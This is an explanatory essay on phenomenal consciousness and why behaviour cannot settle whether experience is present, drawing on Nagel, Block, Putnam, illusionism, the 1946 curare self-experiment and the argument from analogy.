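# Consciousness as internal experience, and the problem of inferring it from behaviour

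## What consciousness means when it means experience

Consciousness, in the sense that has most puzzled philosophers, means experience, such as the pain of a toothache, the look of a red door, or the dread in a nightmare. Philosophers call it phenomenal consciousness to distinguish it from other things called consciousness, like being awake, reacting when someone speaks, or knowing one's own mind. A being is conscious in this sense if it experiences anything at all, even if it isn't intelligent and can't talk.

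Each person has their own experience at first hand, but an observer has only what that person does, says and later recalls, along with what instruments detect in the body. Surgeons face this problem when a patient lies still on the operating table, neurologists when someone opens her eyes after a brain injury but follows no commands, and sleep researchers when a volunteer wakes up and says that nothing was going on. People have often inferred that someone who doesn't respond isn't conscious. Whether that is a good inference depends partly on what "conscious" means.

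### Pointing at experience

The usual starting point is the philosopher Thomas Nagel's formula in *What is it like to be a bat?* (1974), that an organism has conscious experience if "there is something it is like to be that organism". Nagel chose bats because most people accept that they, as mammals, have experience, even though they find their way by echolocation. A person who imagines hanging upside down in an attic is imagining only what it would be like for a person to behave as a bat does. Nagel's question is what it is like for the bat, if it is like anything. He also wrote that it is "very difficult to say in general what provides evidence" of experience, and his formula doesn't remove that difficulty.

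Nagel's formula works only for readers who already have experience and recognise what he is talking about. It rewords the idea of experience without breaking experience into parts or providing a test for it.

In *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel defines consciousness by example, because he thinks the more respectable kinds of definition all fail here. Defining it by its parts, as one defines a rectangle, would require agreement on what the parts are. Defining it by its causal role, as one defines the heart as the organ that pumps blood, would require agreement on what experience does. Synonyms, including "what-it's-like-ness", are open to the same disputes as the original word. His method is like teaching somebody the word "furniture" by naming tables, chairs and desks as examples and sinks and vacuum cleaners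 as non-examples, and trusting the listener to catch on.

His positive cases include the sight of a page, the colours that appear when one presses on closed eyes, the pain of a headache, a tune sung in the head, sudden fear on the road, and dreams. His negative cases include the growth of fingernails and the release of growth hormone in the brain. Some of the negative cases are mental, which stops the listener from concluding that "experience" is just another word for mind. For example, a person still knows that six times four is twenty-four while thinking about lunch, but the knowledge has no feel then. Experience is the most obvious feature that the positive cases have and the negative cases lack.

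Schwitzgebel acknowledges that defining consciousness by example assumes that one obvious feature fits his lists of examples. If he drew rectangles for his eight-year-old daughter on the left of an envelope and other shapes on the right, she could in principle decide that "rectangle" meant a rectangular thing on the left. She wouldn't, because children don't think that way, and he assumes that adults given examples of experience will also pick out the obvious feature. The feature also has to be real. If pains, colours and dreams had nothing important in common, the word "consciousness" would name a hodgepodge.

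Schwitzgebel keeps disputed cases off his lists of positive and negative examples, so nobody has to decide in advance whether people constantly feel their shoes when they are not attending to their feet, or whether a snail feels anything when someone touches its eyestalk. Two of his negative examples are more questionable than the rest. One is a picture that an experimenter flashes for a few milliseconds and then covers with another; the evidence that people don't experience it comes largely from what they say. The other is dreamless sleep, which, he writes, "we normally think" involves no experience. *AI and Consciousness*, a later book manuscript (Schwitzgebel 2026), does not include dreamless sleep among its negative examples, and the definition works just as well without it.

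### Searle's timetable

In *Consciousness*, the philosopher John Searle (2000) says the word is easy to define if the aim is only to identify what is being studied, not to give a finished scientific account of it. He defines consciousness as "inner, qualitative, subjective states and processes of sentience or awareness". In his account, it starts when a person wakes from dreamless sleep and lasts until she falls asleep again, dies or goes into a coma. He counts dreams as a form of consciousness.

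The words about qualitative, subjective states are close to Nagel's idea. But the timetable excludes coma and dreamless sleep from consciousness by definition, though whether people in those states have any experience is a question of fact.

What the timetable claims depends on the meaning of "dreamless". If the word means "without any experience", the timetable is true but useless, because nobody can tell by looking at a sleeper which parts of the night are without experience. If it has its ordinary meaning, sleep without a dream or sleep from which one recalls no dream, the timetable makes a factual claim, either that dreams are the only experience possible in sleep or that any other experience would have left a memory. Those claims may be right, but they do not follow from the meaning of "consciousness".

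To find out what in the brain goes with consciousness, scientists compare conscious states with unconscious ones, so they need at least one state that they can safely call unconscious. In *Are we really unconscious in "unconscious" states?*, Nilsen, Juel and colleagues (2022) point out that deep sleep and general anaesthesia have long filled that role, and they warn of circular reasoning. Suppose a team records slow brain waves in deep sleep and takes them as a sign that consciousness has gone. If someone then proposes that slow waves abolish consciousness and cites deep sleep as confirmation, the theory has not been tested, because the team had already assumed that deep sleep is unconscious. Nilsen and colleagues do accept that experience is absent in brain death, when a recording of the brain's electrical activity is flat.

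Searle's description of conscious states is enough to identify what he means by consciousness, so he did not need to specify when they begin and end. In a review essay five years later, Searle (2005) wrote only that they "typically begin" when one wakes from a dreamless sleep. This claim is weaker, but it still treats dreamless sleep as being without experience.

Ned Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, raised a different objection to an earlier version of the definition, which is that it points at too many things. When a person wakes, her eyes open, she sees the room again, she answers questions, and she can plan the day and reflect on how badly she slept. Pointing at that moment does not distinguish experience from everything else that returns with it.

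### What arrives together and can come apart

Wakefulness, the aroused state marked by open eyes and a waking brain rhythm, is a different concept from experience. People have experiences when they dream, so experience does not require wakefulness. Wakefulness probably does not guarantee experience either. Luppi, Cain and colleagues (2021), in *Mechanisms Underlying Disorders of Consciousness*, cite patients with unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, formerly called the vegetative state, who go through cycles of sleeping and waking without any behavioural sign of awareness. This example proves the point only if at least some of these patients have no experience, which is hard to establish.

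Responsiveness is a type of behaviour, an observable reaction to a stimulus or command that is more than a reflex. Muscle-relaxing drugs can abolish it in a patient who is wide awake. Luppi and colleagues describe surgical patients whom others mistook for unconscious because they did not move.

Experience is connected when the person's surroundings affect it, and disconnected when they don't, as in most dreams and in the dissociated states that the anaesthetic ketamine produces. Connection is a matter of degree, and a person can be fully conscious with very little of it. Searle imagines waking in a completely dark and silent room, alert and full of thoughts but sensing little more than the weight of the covers.

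Block calls a mental state access-conscious if its content is available as a premise in reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. These three uses together are sufficient, but Block does not require speech, because he wants chimpanzees to qualify. He still thinks that the ability to report is often the best practical guide to access consciousness.

To show how access might occur without experience, Block imagines a patient with what he calls superblindsight. Real blindsight follows damage to the primary visual cortex. Patients say they see nothing in part of the visual field, yet some guess reliably what is there when an experimenter offers a short list of options. The imaginary patient needs no list. He just knows that there is an X on his blind side, much as some people just know which way is north, but he has no visual experience of it. For the reverse case, Block imagines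 an animal that still has experience after an injury has destroyed its centres of reasoning and rational control. David Chalmers (1997), in *Availability*, also treats the distinction as conceptual, on the ground that one can imagine either without the other. Imagined cases cannot settle the further dispute over whether healthy waking people experience more than they can access.

Self-awareness seems narrower than experience. Searle mentions a usage in which a state is conscious only if it is about one's own mental states, so worrying about a pain would count but the pain itself would not. Some philosophers argue that self-awareness and experience are more closely tied. David Rosenthal starts from the idea that conscious states are the mental states we are conscious of being in, and concludes that a conscious state comes with a thought about that state. Schwitzgebel replies that this argument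 uses "conscious" in two senses. Being conscious of something can mean knowing about it, while a conscious state can mean one that somebody experiences. People may know about all their experiences, but the meaning of the word "conscious" is not enough to show that they do.

Memory and report are easy to confuse with experience because people rely on them to learn about experience, even their own. Nilsen and colleagues ask what it was like to be you at four o'clock last night. Most people can't remember anything, either because they experienced nothing or because they had an experience that left no trace. No one can experience the absence of experience, so a sleeper can't have observed that there was none. Schwitzgebel compares a person who generalises from the experiences she knows about to someone who polls the regulars at a masonic lodge and concludes that everyone is a freemason. Reporting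 an experience requires not only a memory of it but also words, a working voice or hand, and some willingness to answer.

The table applies these distinctions to five cases.

| | Alert adult | Dreamer who recalls the dream on waking | Paralysed but awake surgical patient | Patient with unresponsive wakefulness syndrome | Sleepwalker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | present | present | present | unknown | unknown |
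| Wakefulness | present | absent | present | present | unknown |
| Responsiveness | present | absent | absent | absent | present |
| Connectedness | present | absent | present | unknown | unknown |
| Access consciousness | present | unknown | present | unknown | unknown |
| Self-awareness | present | unknown | present | unknown | unknown |
| Memory afterwards | present | present | unknown | unknown | unknown |
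| Report at the time | present | absent | absent | absent | absent |

Some of the marks need explaining. A dreamer may reason inside the dream, but the reasoning guides no real action, so it is unclear whether it meets Block's definition. Whether the surgical patient will remember anything later is unknown because many anaesthetics impair memory. The sleepwalker is asleep with his eyes open, so the usual signs of wakefulness conflict. He counts as responsive because he steps round the furniture, but he may have no experience at all, let alone experience connected to the room. Nilsen and colleagues cite sleepwalking as a possible case of complex behaviour without experience. The paralysed patient, by contrast, does not move but may be in pain.

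A doctor can fill in three rows for a patient with unresponsive wakefulness syndrome by observing her at the bedside. She is awake, does not respond and reports nothing. If the doctor also writes "absent" in the top row, for experience, that is a conclusion that needs an argument to support it.

### One word, several jobs

The other uses of "conscious" are also correct, and each has a test that suits it. A paramedic who reports that a patient is unconscious means that she does not respond, which is what the hospital needs to know. According to *Quantifying arousal and awareness in altered states of consciousness*, doctors treat open eyes as a sign of arousal and infer awareness from the ability to follow commands. Someone who is conscious of the time knows roughly what time it is.

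An argument goes wrong when its premises concern one sense of "consciousness" and its conclusion concerns another. Block calls consciousness a mongrel concept and compares it with "degree of heat", a term that experimenters in seventeenth-century Florence used for both temperature and heat. Source A came out hotter than source B when they tested whether each could melt paraffin, but B came out hotter when they measured how much ice each melted in a given time. Both measurements were sound, and they seemed contradictory only because they were treated as measurements of the same thing.

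A similar confusion can arise in an operating theatre. *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum*, a review of that drug's effects, notes that clinical anaesthesia has long used movement or response to command as a proxy for consciousness. When "unconscious" is used this way, an unresponsive patient is unconscious almost by definition. It is also true by definition that an unconscious patient feels nothing, but only if "unconscious" means having no experience. The two statements therefore don't show that an unresponsive patient feels nothing, because they use the word in different senses.

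Block was criticising an argument about what consciousness is for. Blindsight patients say that they do not see the things in their blind field, and they cannot reason with the information or act on it as a sighted person would. Several theorists inferred that the function of experience is to make information usable. But these patients also lack access, and making information usable is what access is. Searle argued similarly from epileptics who go on walking, driving or playing the piano during a seizure, in a routine and mechanical way. He took them to lack both consciousness and flexible behaviour, and concluded that consciousness helps to produce flexibility. An onlooker can see that they have lost flexibility, but it is a further claim that they have lost all experience.

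Atkinson and Davies (1995) replied in *Consciousness without conflation* that cognitive psychology is less confused than Block suspects, and that some of its reasoning is plausible given the everyday view of how experience and access are related. That seems fair, since a scientist who infers lost experience from lost access may believe, as a separate premise, that the two occur together. But she then needs evidence for that premise, and it cannot come from the patient whose experience is in doubt.

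### If the illusionists are right

Illusionists reject part of what many philosophers believe about experience, and their critics often accuse them of rejecting experience itself. *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism* (Keith Frankish, 2024) explains that they deny that experience has irreducibly subjective properties, which only the subject can know, directly, and which no account of what the brain and body do could capture. Pain, for example, is in one sense a huge complex of physiological, psychological and behavioural reactions to harm. Many philosophers think it also involves a simple inner awfulness, distinct from all these reactions. Frankish thinks there are only the reactions, which the brain monitors and represents to itself in simplified form, much as icons on a screen represent the workings of a computer. This simplified picture is useful, and it leaves people convinced that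 they are experiencing a private quality.

The philosopher Galen Strawson finds this view monstrous because, he writes, if it were true there would be no suffering, despite torture, famine and disease. Frankish answers that Hippocrates denied that epilepsy was a divine affliction without denying that people had seizures, and that biologists gave up the vital force without denying that people were alive. Strawson's rejoinder is that Dennett, the best-known defender of such views, keeps the word "consciousness" but reverses its meaning.

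The dispute is partly about how much theory is built into the ordinary word, and defining it by example builds in rather little. Schwitzgebel, who gave such a definition in a commentary on Frankish, expressly declined to assume that experiences are private, non-physical or immune to error. Frankish accepted this modest concept as a neutral description of what every theory has to explain, though he did not think it refuted illusionism. In his reply to the commentators, *Not Disillusioned* (2016), he wrote that the thing to be explained is what we call conscious experience, and that it is an open question whether this involves phenomenal properties or the illusion of them. A realist and an illusionist can therefore both ask whether a sleeper is having an experience, and use the same examples to define "experience".

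Most of the questions that matter at a bedside remain even if illusionism is true. Was the paralysed patient in pain? Does the woman who follows no command hear her family? When a volunteer wakes and reports nothing, did she experience nothing, or did she forget? An illusionist takes these as questions about functional states of the brain and body, which makes them no easier to answer. François Kammerer, who favours a strong form of illusionism, discusses phenomenal consciousness in *Sentientism Still Under Threat* (2024) but remarks that the whole discussion could be recast in terms of "quasi-phenomenal" consciousness, meaning whatever it is about our states that disposes us to think they have the special properties of phenomenal consciousness.

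If experience is a matter of what the brain and body do, then nothing could match a person in every such respect and still lack experience. This view also changes the problem of judging experience from outside. Frankish argues that those who believe in irreducibly subjective properties can never confirm that a given brain state goes with one, and can only correlate brain states with reactions that they take to be symptoms of such properties. For the illusionist, the observer is looking for a set of bodily processes, which could in principle be detected, though this may be very hard in a motionless patient.

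Illusionists still have to say which processes count as consciousness, and their answer affects which animals and patients they can call conscious. If being conscious required a disposition to judge that one is having experiences, then by definition a snail would presumably not be conscious, and a badly injured patient might not be either. Schwitzgebel objects to any account that settles the question so quickly. Frankish's more recent version leaves it open. He locates consciousness in the reactions that the brain monitors, and holds that the monitoring only produces the belief that there is something more than those reactions. On that view, a patient too badly injured to form any judgement about her own state could still be in pain.

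## Why behaviour alone does not settle whether there is experience

A patient who cannot move or speak may be in pain, and an observer who waits for signs of it will miss it. Observers can also make the opposite mistake and attribute feelings to something that only acts as if it had them. The first mistake would be impossible if experience required behaviour, so that a being which does nothing feels nothing. The second would be impossible if behaviour guaranteed experience, so that anything which acts in every way like a person in pain is in pain. Someone can accept either claim and reject the other, so they need separate tests.

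### Does experience require behaviour?

In the 1930s some philosophers reached a version of this claim by asking what sentences about the mind mean. Carl Hempel, in *The Logical Analysis of Psychology* (1935), held that the meaning of a sentence is the conditions that would verify it. To verify that Paul has a toothache, one could watch him weep and gesture, ask him what is wrong, find a decayed tooth, and measure changes in his blood pressure and nervous system. For Hempel, "Paul has a toothache" is shorthand for a list of such observations and does not refer to anything further that only Paul can observe.

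Gilbert Ryle reached a related view in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) by looking at how people ordinarily talk. He argued that many mental words describe dispositions, which are tendencies to do certain things in certain circumstances. A glass is brittle if it would shatter when struck, even if nobody ever strikes it. Block explains in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that, for Ryle, brittleness does not cause the breaking. To call a glass brittle is only to say that it breaks easily. Likewise, to say that a woman is in pain is to say what she would do, such as wince if someone pressed on the sore place. Vanity fits this account better than pain does, and Ryle thought that something was wrong with his chapter on sensation.

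Philosophers call this family of views logical behaviourism. In *Brains and Behavior*, Putnam (1965) compares it to the way logicians built numbers out of sets and could still do arithmetic without believing that numbers exist in addition to sets. A behaviourist could likewise still talk about pains without believing in an immaterial mind or claiming that people who complain of pain are talking about their brains. The view would also make other minds easy to know, since anyone can observe behaviour.

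Putnam thought that no philosopher of his day still believed that every sentence about the mind translates into sentences about behaviour. Many did accept the weaker claim that the meaning of "pain" guarantees some connection with behaviour, if only that people in pain normally wince or cry out. Putnam answers by comparing "pain" to the names of diseases. Doctors once recognised polio by its symptoms. After they discovered the virus, they decided that some patients with all the symptoms had not had polio, and they could also make sense of a patient having polio with none of the textbook symptoms. So "polio" had always meant the disease that normally causes the symptoms, not the symptoms themselves. Putnam thinks pain is likewise the normal cause of winces and groans, so it can occur without them.

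To show that people can be in pain without behaving as if they are, Putnam describes a community of super-Spartans, whose adults have trained themselves to suppress every involuntary sign of pain. They don't scream, sweat or clench their fists. They may admit to being in agony, but only in "pleasant well-modulated voices". They feel pain and dislike it as much as anyone does, but they make a great effort of will to hide it because their ideology demands it.

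Putnam imagines "super-Spartans", whose adults feel pain but suppress every involuntary sign of it. A behaviourist might reply that their children still cry. Putnam therefore supposes that, after millions of years, their children are born able to talk and already sharing the adults' beliefs about pain, so that nobody in the community ever shows pain without meaning to. One adult then gives up these beliefs and starts to groan, and he says that his pains are no more intense than the ones he used to hide. A behaviourist who makes natural pain behaviour a condition of pain would have to say that it is proper to ascribe pain to the whole species only because this one man lived, which Putnam finds absurd.

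Putnam's super-Spartans still talk about their pains, so he also imagines an "X-world" whose inhabitants pretend not to know what pain is. One of them may think that he will scream if the pain lasts another minute, and that this would disgrace his family, but he says nothing and his face does not change. If this story contains no hidden contradiction, the statement that someone is in pain does not by itself imply anything about how they behave, or even about how they normally or probably behave.

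### A man who could not move

Putnam's cases are imaginary, but there is a real one involving curare, a South American hunting poison that stops nerves from working the muscles. Nineteenth-century physiologists used it to keep animals still during experiments, and many people had long assumed that it also dulled sensation. According to *Making the anaesthetised animal into a boundary object*, a history of the 1875 Royal Commission on vivisection, the physiologist Claude Bernard questioned this because frog limbs he had kept isolated from the drug still reacted to a prick, and because people who had survived curare poisoning reported that they had been conscious throughout. The survivors' reports are better evidence, since a frog's leg may jerk by reflex.

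In 1876 British law followed Bernard's view and refused to count curare as an anaesthetic, but the argument went on. *What We Owe to Experiments on Animals* (1904) quotes a Professor Rüffer, who maintained that the larger doses used in laboratories also abolish sensation, and cited men who had recovered from accidental poisoning. Large doses of curare stop breathing, so these men may have lost consciousness from lack of oxygen rather than from any effect of the drug on the brain. *Curare* (1916), a short note, complained that the case for spared sensation rested mainly on "tradition and fine writing", and that only the statements of people who had recovered could support it.

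By the 1940s the question had become urgent, because some anaesthetists believed that curare was a sedative and were giving it to surgical patients with only a local anaesthetic or none. *The Man Who Purposefully Paralyzed Himself*, from the physicians' podcast The Curious Clinicians, retells how the American anaesthetist Scott Smith tested the drug on himself. On 10 January 1946 his colleagues gave him a purified extract of curare while they recorded the electrical activity of his brain. They had agreed that he would speak for as long as he could and then signal with whatever muscles still worked. The infusion started at 2:11 in the afternoon, and by 2:20 he could not speak but could nod and twitch his fingers. At 2:26, after a further dose, he could no longer open his eyes, but he was still answering questions correctly and could feel pain. Over the next twenty minutes he lost all remaining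 voluntary movement and the ability to breathe, and at 2:45 his colleagues put a tube down his windpipe. They gave him the first dose of an antidote at 2:51, and by six o'clock he felt weak but otherwise normal.

Smith had been awake throughout the experiment and dictated an account afterwards. The team published the experiment in 1947. In an interview thirty years later, he likened the minutes before the tube went in to drowning and said he would "give anything to be able to take one deep breath".

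While Smith was completely paralysed, he could give his colleagues no sign that he was conscious. The evidence that he was conscious is what he remembered. It is good evidence because he remembered particular things that happened to him, which is hard to explain if he experienced nothing. Had he remembered nothing, his colleagues would have learned much less. *Paralyzed while awake. Part 1*, an anaesthetist's review of such studies, describes how Schuller and colleagues paralysed ten anaesthesia staff in 2015 but kept the drug out of one arm with an inflated cuff. Unlike Smith, these volunteers could answer questions while paralysed, using hand signals. One of them said, "I honestly felt that I was going to die".

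### What the behaviourist can say about dispositions

Behaviourists can account for someone who is in pain but keeps still, because they consider how a person is disposed to behave as well as how she actually moves. In Ryle's example, a glass is brittle even while it sits intact in a cupboard, because it would shatter if struck. On this view, a stoical patient is likewise in pain if she would groan when she relaxed her guard.

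At 2:45, however, nothing anyone said or did would have made Smith move. If a person's dispositions are what they would do in response to each possible stimulus, Smith had lost every disposition to show that he was choking. He may still have been disposed to describe it later, but a drug that stopped him from forming memories would have removed that disposition too, and the choking would have been just as unpleasant at the time.

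Block suggests on the behaviourist's behalf that capacities are a better choice than dispositions. A capacity concerns what someone would do if certain internal conditions also held, such as having no curare in the blood. Smith kept the capacity to cry out in this sense. But a deeply anaesthetised patient would also cry out during surgery if there were no anaesthetic in her blood, and nobody wants to conclude that she is in pain. The behaviourist has to explain why curare only blocks the expression of pain, while a good anaesthetic removes the pain. The natural explanation is that curare acts on the junction between nerve and muscle, while anaesthetics act on the brain. The behaviourist has therefore had to use a fact about what happens inside the body to decide which behaviour counts.

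This problem affects Hempel's version less because his list of observations included changes in the nervous system. Smith could therefore count as conscious based on what happens in his brain. But this helps only because Hempel never limited his observations to outward behaviour.

The inhabitants of the X-world would presumably groan if they stopped believing that groaning was disgraceful. But stating this disposition requires mentioning what they believe and want, and the behaviourist promised to explain those mental states in terms of behaviour too. The same problem arises in ordinary cases. In an example Block takes from Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach, a man who wants an ice cream will reach for one only if he knows it is an ice cream and has no stronger reason to refuse. *Some objections to behaviorism* (Speaks, 2006) also lists the difficulty of analysing one mental state without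 appealing to others as a problem for Ryle.

Putnam argues that evidence other than behaviour could show that the people of the X-world feel pain, even though they behave exactly like people who have never felt it. A behaviourist might otherwise dismiss the X-world as a story that nobody could test. Putnam imagines that human brains turn out to emit waves which a simple scheme decodes into English, and that the decoded sentences match what people are thinking. If the brains of X-worlders emit similar waves, and the decoded text is full of complaints about pain, the best conclusion is that they are in pain. The behaviourist may object that nobody has verified the code for X-worlders. Putnam replies that nobody has heated cadmium on the sun either, yet scientists infer from lines in the spectrum of sunlight that the sun contains cadmium.

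He thinks such an inference could be revised. If the X-worlders' brains also emitted a second kind of wave, and it decoded into gloating about how well they had fooled the earthlings, scientists would have good reason to reconsider. An observer who has no sign of pain therefore still has plenty to investigate. He does assume, though, that the observer knows far more about how brains produce thoughts than anyone knew in 1965.

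Smith's experiment shows that a human being can have experiences while showing no behaviour. But he had behaved normally all his life until then, so a behaviourist could still hold that experience requires behaviour at some time. Only the imaginary cases count against that view. Putnam grants that people could hardly have learned to talk about pain if nobody had ever winced. He thinks such behaviour is necessary for having the word, but that pain itself could exist without it.

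### Does behaviour guarantee experience?

Actors can groan on stage without being in pain. Block points out that we can imagine perfect pretenders, who behave in every respect as if they were in pain but never are, as easily as we can imagine perfect Spartans, who feel pain but never show it. But a pretender still has experiences, since he sees his audience and may worry about whether they believe him. The example therefore shows only that pain behaviour does not guarantee pain. A stranger example is needed to show that no behaviour guarantees any experience at all.

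Philosophers use the word "zombie" for something that behaves like a conscious person but has no experience. *Other minds and modern philosophy* (Feser, 2020) introduces the idea as a doubt anyone can raise about other people, that perhaps they only behave as if they had thoughts and feelings, with no awareness behind the behaviour. David Chalmers made a stricter version famous, in which the zombie is a physical copy of a conscious person down to the last particle. He used it to argue that experience is something over and above the physical facts. That argument is very controversial, but the limits of behavioural evidence don't depend on it. Even an illusionist, who rejects the argument, can accept that something with quite different insides might act like a person and have no experience.

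Block's machine is a useful example because he describes completely how it would work. It holds an hour-long typed conversation. Beforehand, a very large team of programmers lists every string of sentences that someone could type within an hour, and keeps those in which one party's contributions all make sense. To give the replies a consistent personality, they might choose what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The remaining strings are stored on tape. When the questioner types a sentence, the machine finds the strings that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second sentence of that string. When the questioner types again, the machine finds the strings that begin with all three sentences so far, picks one and types the fourth, and so on until the hour is up.

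The machine replies sensibly to whatever the questioner types, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster". Any wit in its replies belongs to the programmer who thought of them in advance. Block compares the machine with a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The man's play is brilliant, but once people learn his method, they stop taking it as a sign of his ability.

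*Psychologism and Behaviorism* is about intelligence, and something can have experiences without being intelligent, so the machine's lack of intelligence does not by itself show that it feels nothing. But the example can be adapted to experience. Suppose the questioner asks how Aunt Bertha's tooth is, and the machine types that it kept her awake all night. A programmer wrote that sentence because it would be a plausible answer, and no ache in the machine helped produce it. Anyone who knows this no longer has reason to take the words as a sign of a toothache. The machine might still have some experience, as any machine might, but its conversation is no evidence of it.

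*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, disputes his conclusion and argues that what is wrong with the machine is its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. If that is right, a careful enough account of behaviour could exclude the machine, and the example would not show that one has to look inside. Block anticipates a related objection, that a machine with a fixed tape could not discuss this week's news, and answers that an intelligent castaway could not either.

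### What is conceivable and what is likely

The machine could not exist in anything like the actual world. Block roughly estimates that there are 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation takes about a hundred of them, which gives 10^1500 possible strings, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine need only be logically possible, because the behaviourist's thesis is about what intelligence is. If "intelligent" meant "able to converse sensibly", a stupid machine that conversed sensibly would be a contradiction, like a married bachelor, whatever its size.

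His reply is correct, but it limits what the example can show. A merely possible case can refute a definition, or a claim that one thing guarantees another, but it doesn't make it any more likely that the person across the table is a machine with a tape. Similarly, Chalmers thinks that zombies are conceivable but that the actual laws of nature rule them out. Someone can therefore accept every thought experiment in this debate and still have no doubt that her friends have feelings.

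Simple programs do fool people, however. Block describes one by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If the user typed that her father was afraid of everybody, the program might ask what else came to mind when she thought of her father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Language models are a harder case because they are neither stored tables nor short lists of tricks. In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block reports that functionalists, who define mental states by their causal roles, accuse behaviourism of "liberalism", or ascribing minds to things that have none.

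In 2008 the anaesthetist George Mashour and the philosopher Eric LaRock introduced the opposite of a zombie, the inverse zombie, which appears unconscious but has experience. They observed that surgical patients who are awake and paralysed come close to being one. Smith came close too, but he resembled an unconscious man only in his behaviour, because his brain differed in ways that could have been detected. No comparably clear example of a zombie exists among human beings. Sleepwalkers and people in certain epileptic seizures are doubtful cases, and their behaviour is not quite like that of someone awake. In the known human cases, inferring from stillness that someone feels nothing is riskier than inferring from rich and flexible behaviour that someone feels something.

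### The argument from analogy

The philosophical problem of other minds is to explain why rich behaviour is a good reason to believe in experience, even though it is not a guarantee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* distinguishes an everyday form, in which one may be wrong about what another person feels, from a radical form, in which everyone else might be an automaton. A doctor with an unresponsive patient faces a third kind of problem. Like the radical sceptic, she is asking whether there is any experience at all, but she is asking about one patient and has specific grounds for doubt, such as an injury or a drug.

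The traditional answer to the problem is an argument from analogy, given its classic statement by John Stuart Mill in 1865. Suppose Mary wants to know whether John feels anything when he burns his hand. Applied to this case, Mill's reasoning is as follows.

1. When Mary burns her own hand, she feels pain, and the pain makes her cry out.
2. John has a body like Mary's, and he has just burnt his hand.
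3. John cries out, as Mary does.
4. If two sequences of events are alike at the beginning and at the end, they are probably alike in the middle.
5. So John probably feels pain.

Bertrand Russell gave a similar argument about thirst in *Human Knowledge* (1948). A man knows that when he says "I'm thirsty", it is usually because he is thirsty, so when he hears the words when he isn't, he supposes that someone else is. Russell saw that this inference needs a general principle. If an A caused every B that we have been able to check, then an A probably also caused most of the Bs that we cannot check.

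The usual objection is that Mary has checked only herself. Pritchard calls this reasoning defective because it draws a conclusion about many cases from a correlation in a single, apparently unrepresentative one. Mary is one person among billions, and everything she has observed would be the same if she were the only one with feelings. She also can never check her conclusion about John. An astronomer who reasons by analogy about a distant planet might one day visit it, but Mary cannot have John's pain, since any pain she had would be hers.

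One defender, A. J. Ayer, thought that Mary does not rely on a single case, since she has observed the connection between feeling and behaviour many times and in many settings. This makes her more certain about herself, but all those observations still concern one person. Another defender, Benham, argues in *Analogies and Other Minds* that the objection mistakes analogy for a kind of survey, and that analogies can be well suited to drawing conclusions from single instances. This reply has some merit. A mechanic who has worked out why one car stalls in the rain can reasonably expect another car of the same model to stall for the same reason, without taking a sample, but the mechanic knows that the two cars share the relevant parts.

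Alec Hyslop tries to supply something similar for minds. He warns against arguing from like effects to like causes, because John's cry might have a purely physical cause with no feeling involved. It is safer to argue from like causes to like effects. If physical states of Mary's body produce her pain, the same physical states in John should produce pain in him. Hyslop's version depends much less on behaviour than Mill's, and it gives the right answer about Smith, whose brain was much as it had been that morning although his muscles had stopped working.

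For a healthy adult, all of these premises are about as secure as they could be. For a silent patient, premise 3 of Mill's argument fails, because the patient does not cry out. Hyslop's version does not use that premise, but it requires the patient's brain to be in a state like one that goes with experience in Mary. After a severe injury or a large dose of anaesthetic, the patient's brain is in a very different state, and Mary cannot tell from her own case which of the differences matter. An octopus may pull away from something that harms it, but its body and nervous system are so unlike Mary's that premise 2 gives little support.

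Norman Malcolm, following Wittgenstein, rejected the argument at its first step. If Mary learned what "pain" means only by attending to her own pain, it is unclear how she could even think that someone else is in pain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Solipsism and the Problem of Other Minds* describes a solipsist in this position, who understands "pain" to mean "my pain". On Putnam's account, "pain" means the feeling that people normally express by wincing or saying "ouch". This avoids the difficulty because the word's meaning is not private to Mary, even though her pains are.

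### Minds as the best explanation

Many philosophers now prefer to justify belief in other minds the way physicists justify belief in electrons, which nobody sees but which explain what instruments record. Robert Pargetter argued in 1984 that mental states similarly provide the best explanation of what other people do. The alternatives he considered are that God controls other people like puppets, that only one person's behaviour has mental causes, or that other people's mental states are entirely unlike one's own. Each is less plausible than the ordinary view. Chalmers thinks this sort of argument is about as good a solution as anyone will find.

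The argument may still need a first-hand case. Andrew Melnyk objected that gross behaviour would not justify belief in another mind without some knowledge of one's own. This objection matters most for experience, because a neuroscientist might one day explain every movement of John's hand and mouth by the activity of his nerves and muscles, without mentioning feelings. Mary would still have a reason to think that John has feelings, since it would be odd if she were the only one with feelings among billions of people with similar brains. But that reason depends partly on her knowing that she has feelings herself.

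Healthy adults do many things that having experiences would help explain. They describe dreams, compare hangovers, and wince before they have had time to decide whether to. When a patient does nothing, a lack of experience is only one of several possible explanations. She may be paralysed, deaf, or unable to understand the words. Until someone has tested for these, her silence is poor evidence about whether she has experiences.

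Inference to the best explanation should work better for unfamiliar creatures, because it does not require them to resemble us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this as one of its advantages over analogy. Pain would explain why an animal nurses a wound or gives up food to avoid a shock. But nervous systems also produce protective reactions without experience, as when a person's hand pulls away from a hot pan before the person feels pain. Nobody seriously proposes that all such behaviour in adult humans happens without experience, but for a snail this is a real possibility. Judging how likely it is requires some idea of which behaviour requires experience, which is the question we started with.

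### Behaviour as a criterion

Wittgenstein thought it was a mistake to treat feelings as hidden causes. In *The Blue Book* he distinguished a criterion from a symptom. His example was angina, in the old sense of a throat infection. If medicine defines angina as an inflammation caused by a particular bacillus, the bacillus is the criterion, while an inflamed throat is a symptom that doctors have learned to associate with the disease. Putnam, who compared pain to polio, counted winces and groans as symptoms. Wittgenstein's followers think they are criteria, part of what people learn when they learn the word "pain". A child who doesn't understand that someone screaming with a hand in a car door is in pain hasn't yet learned what "pain" means.

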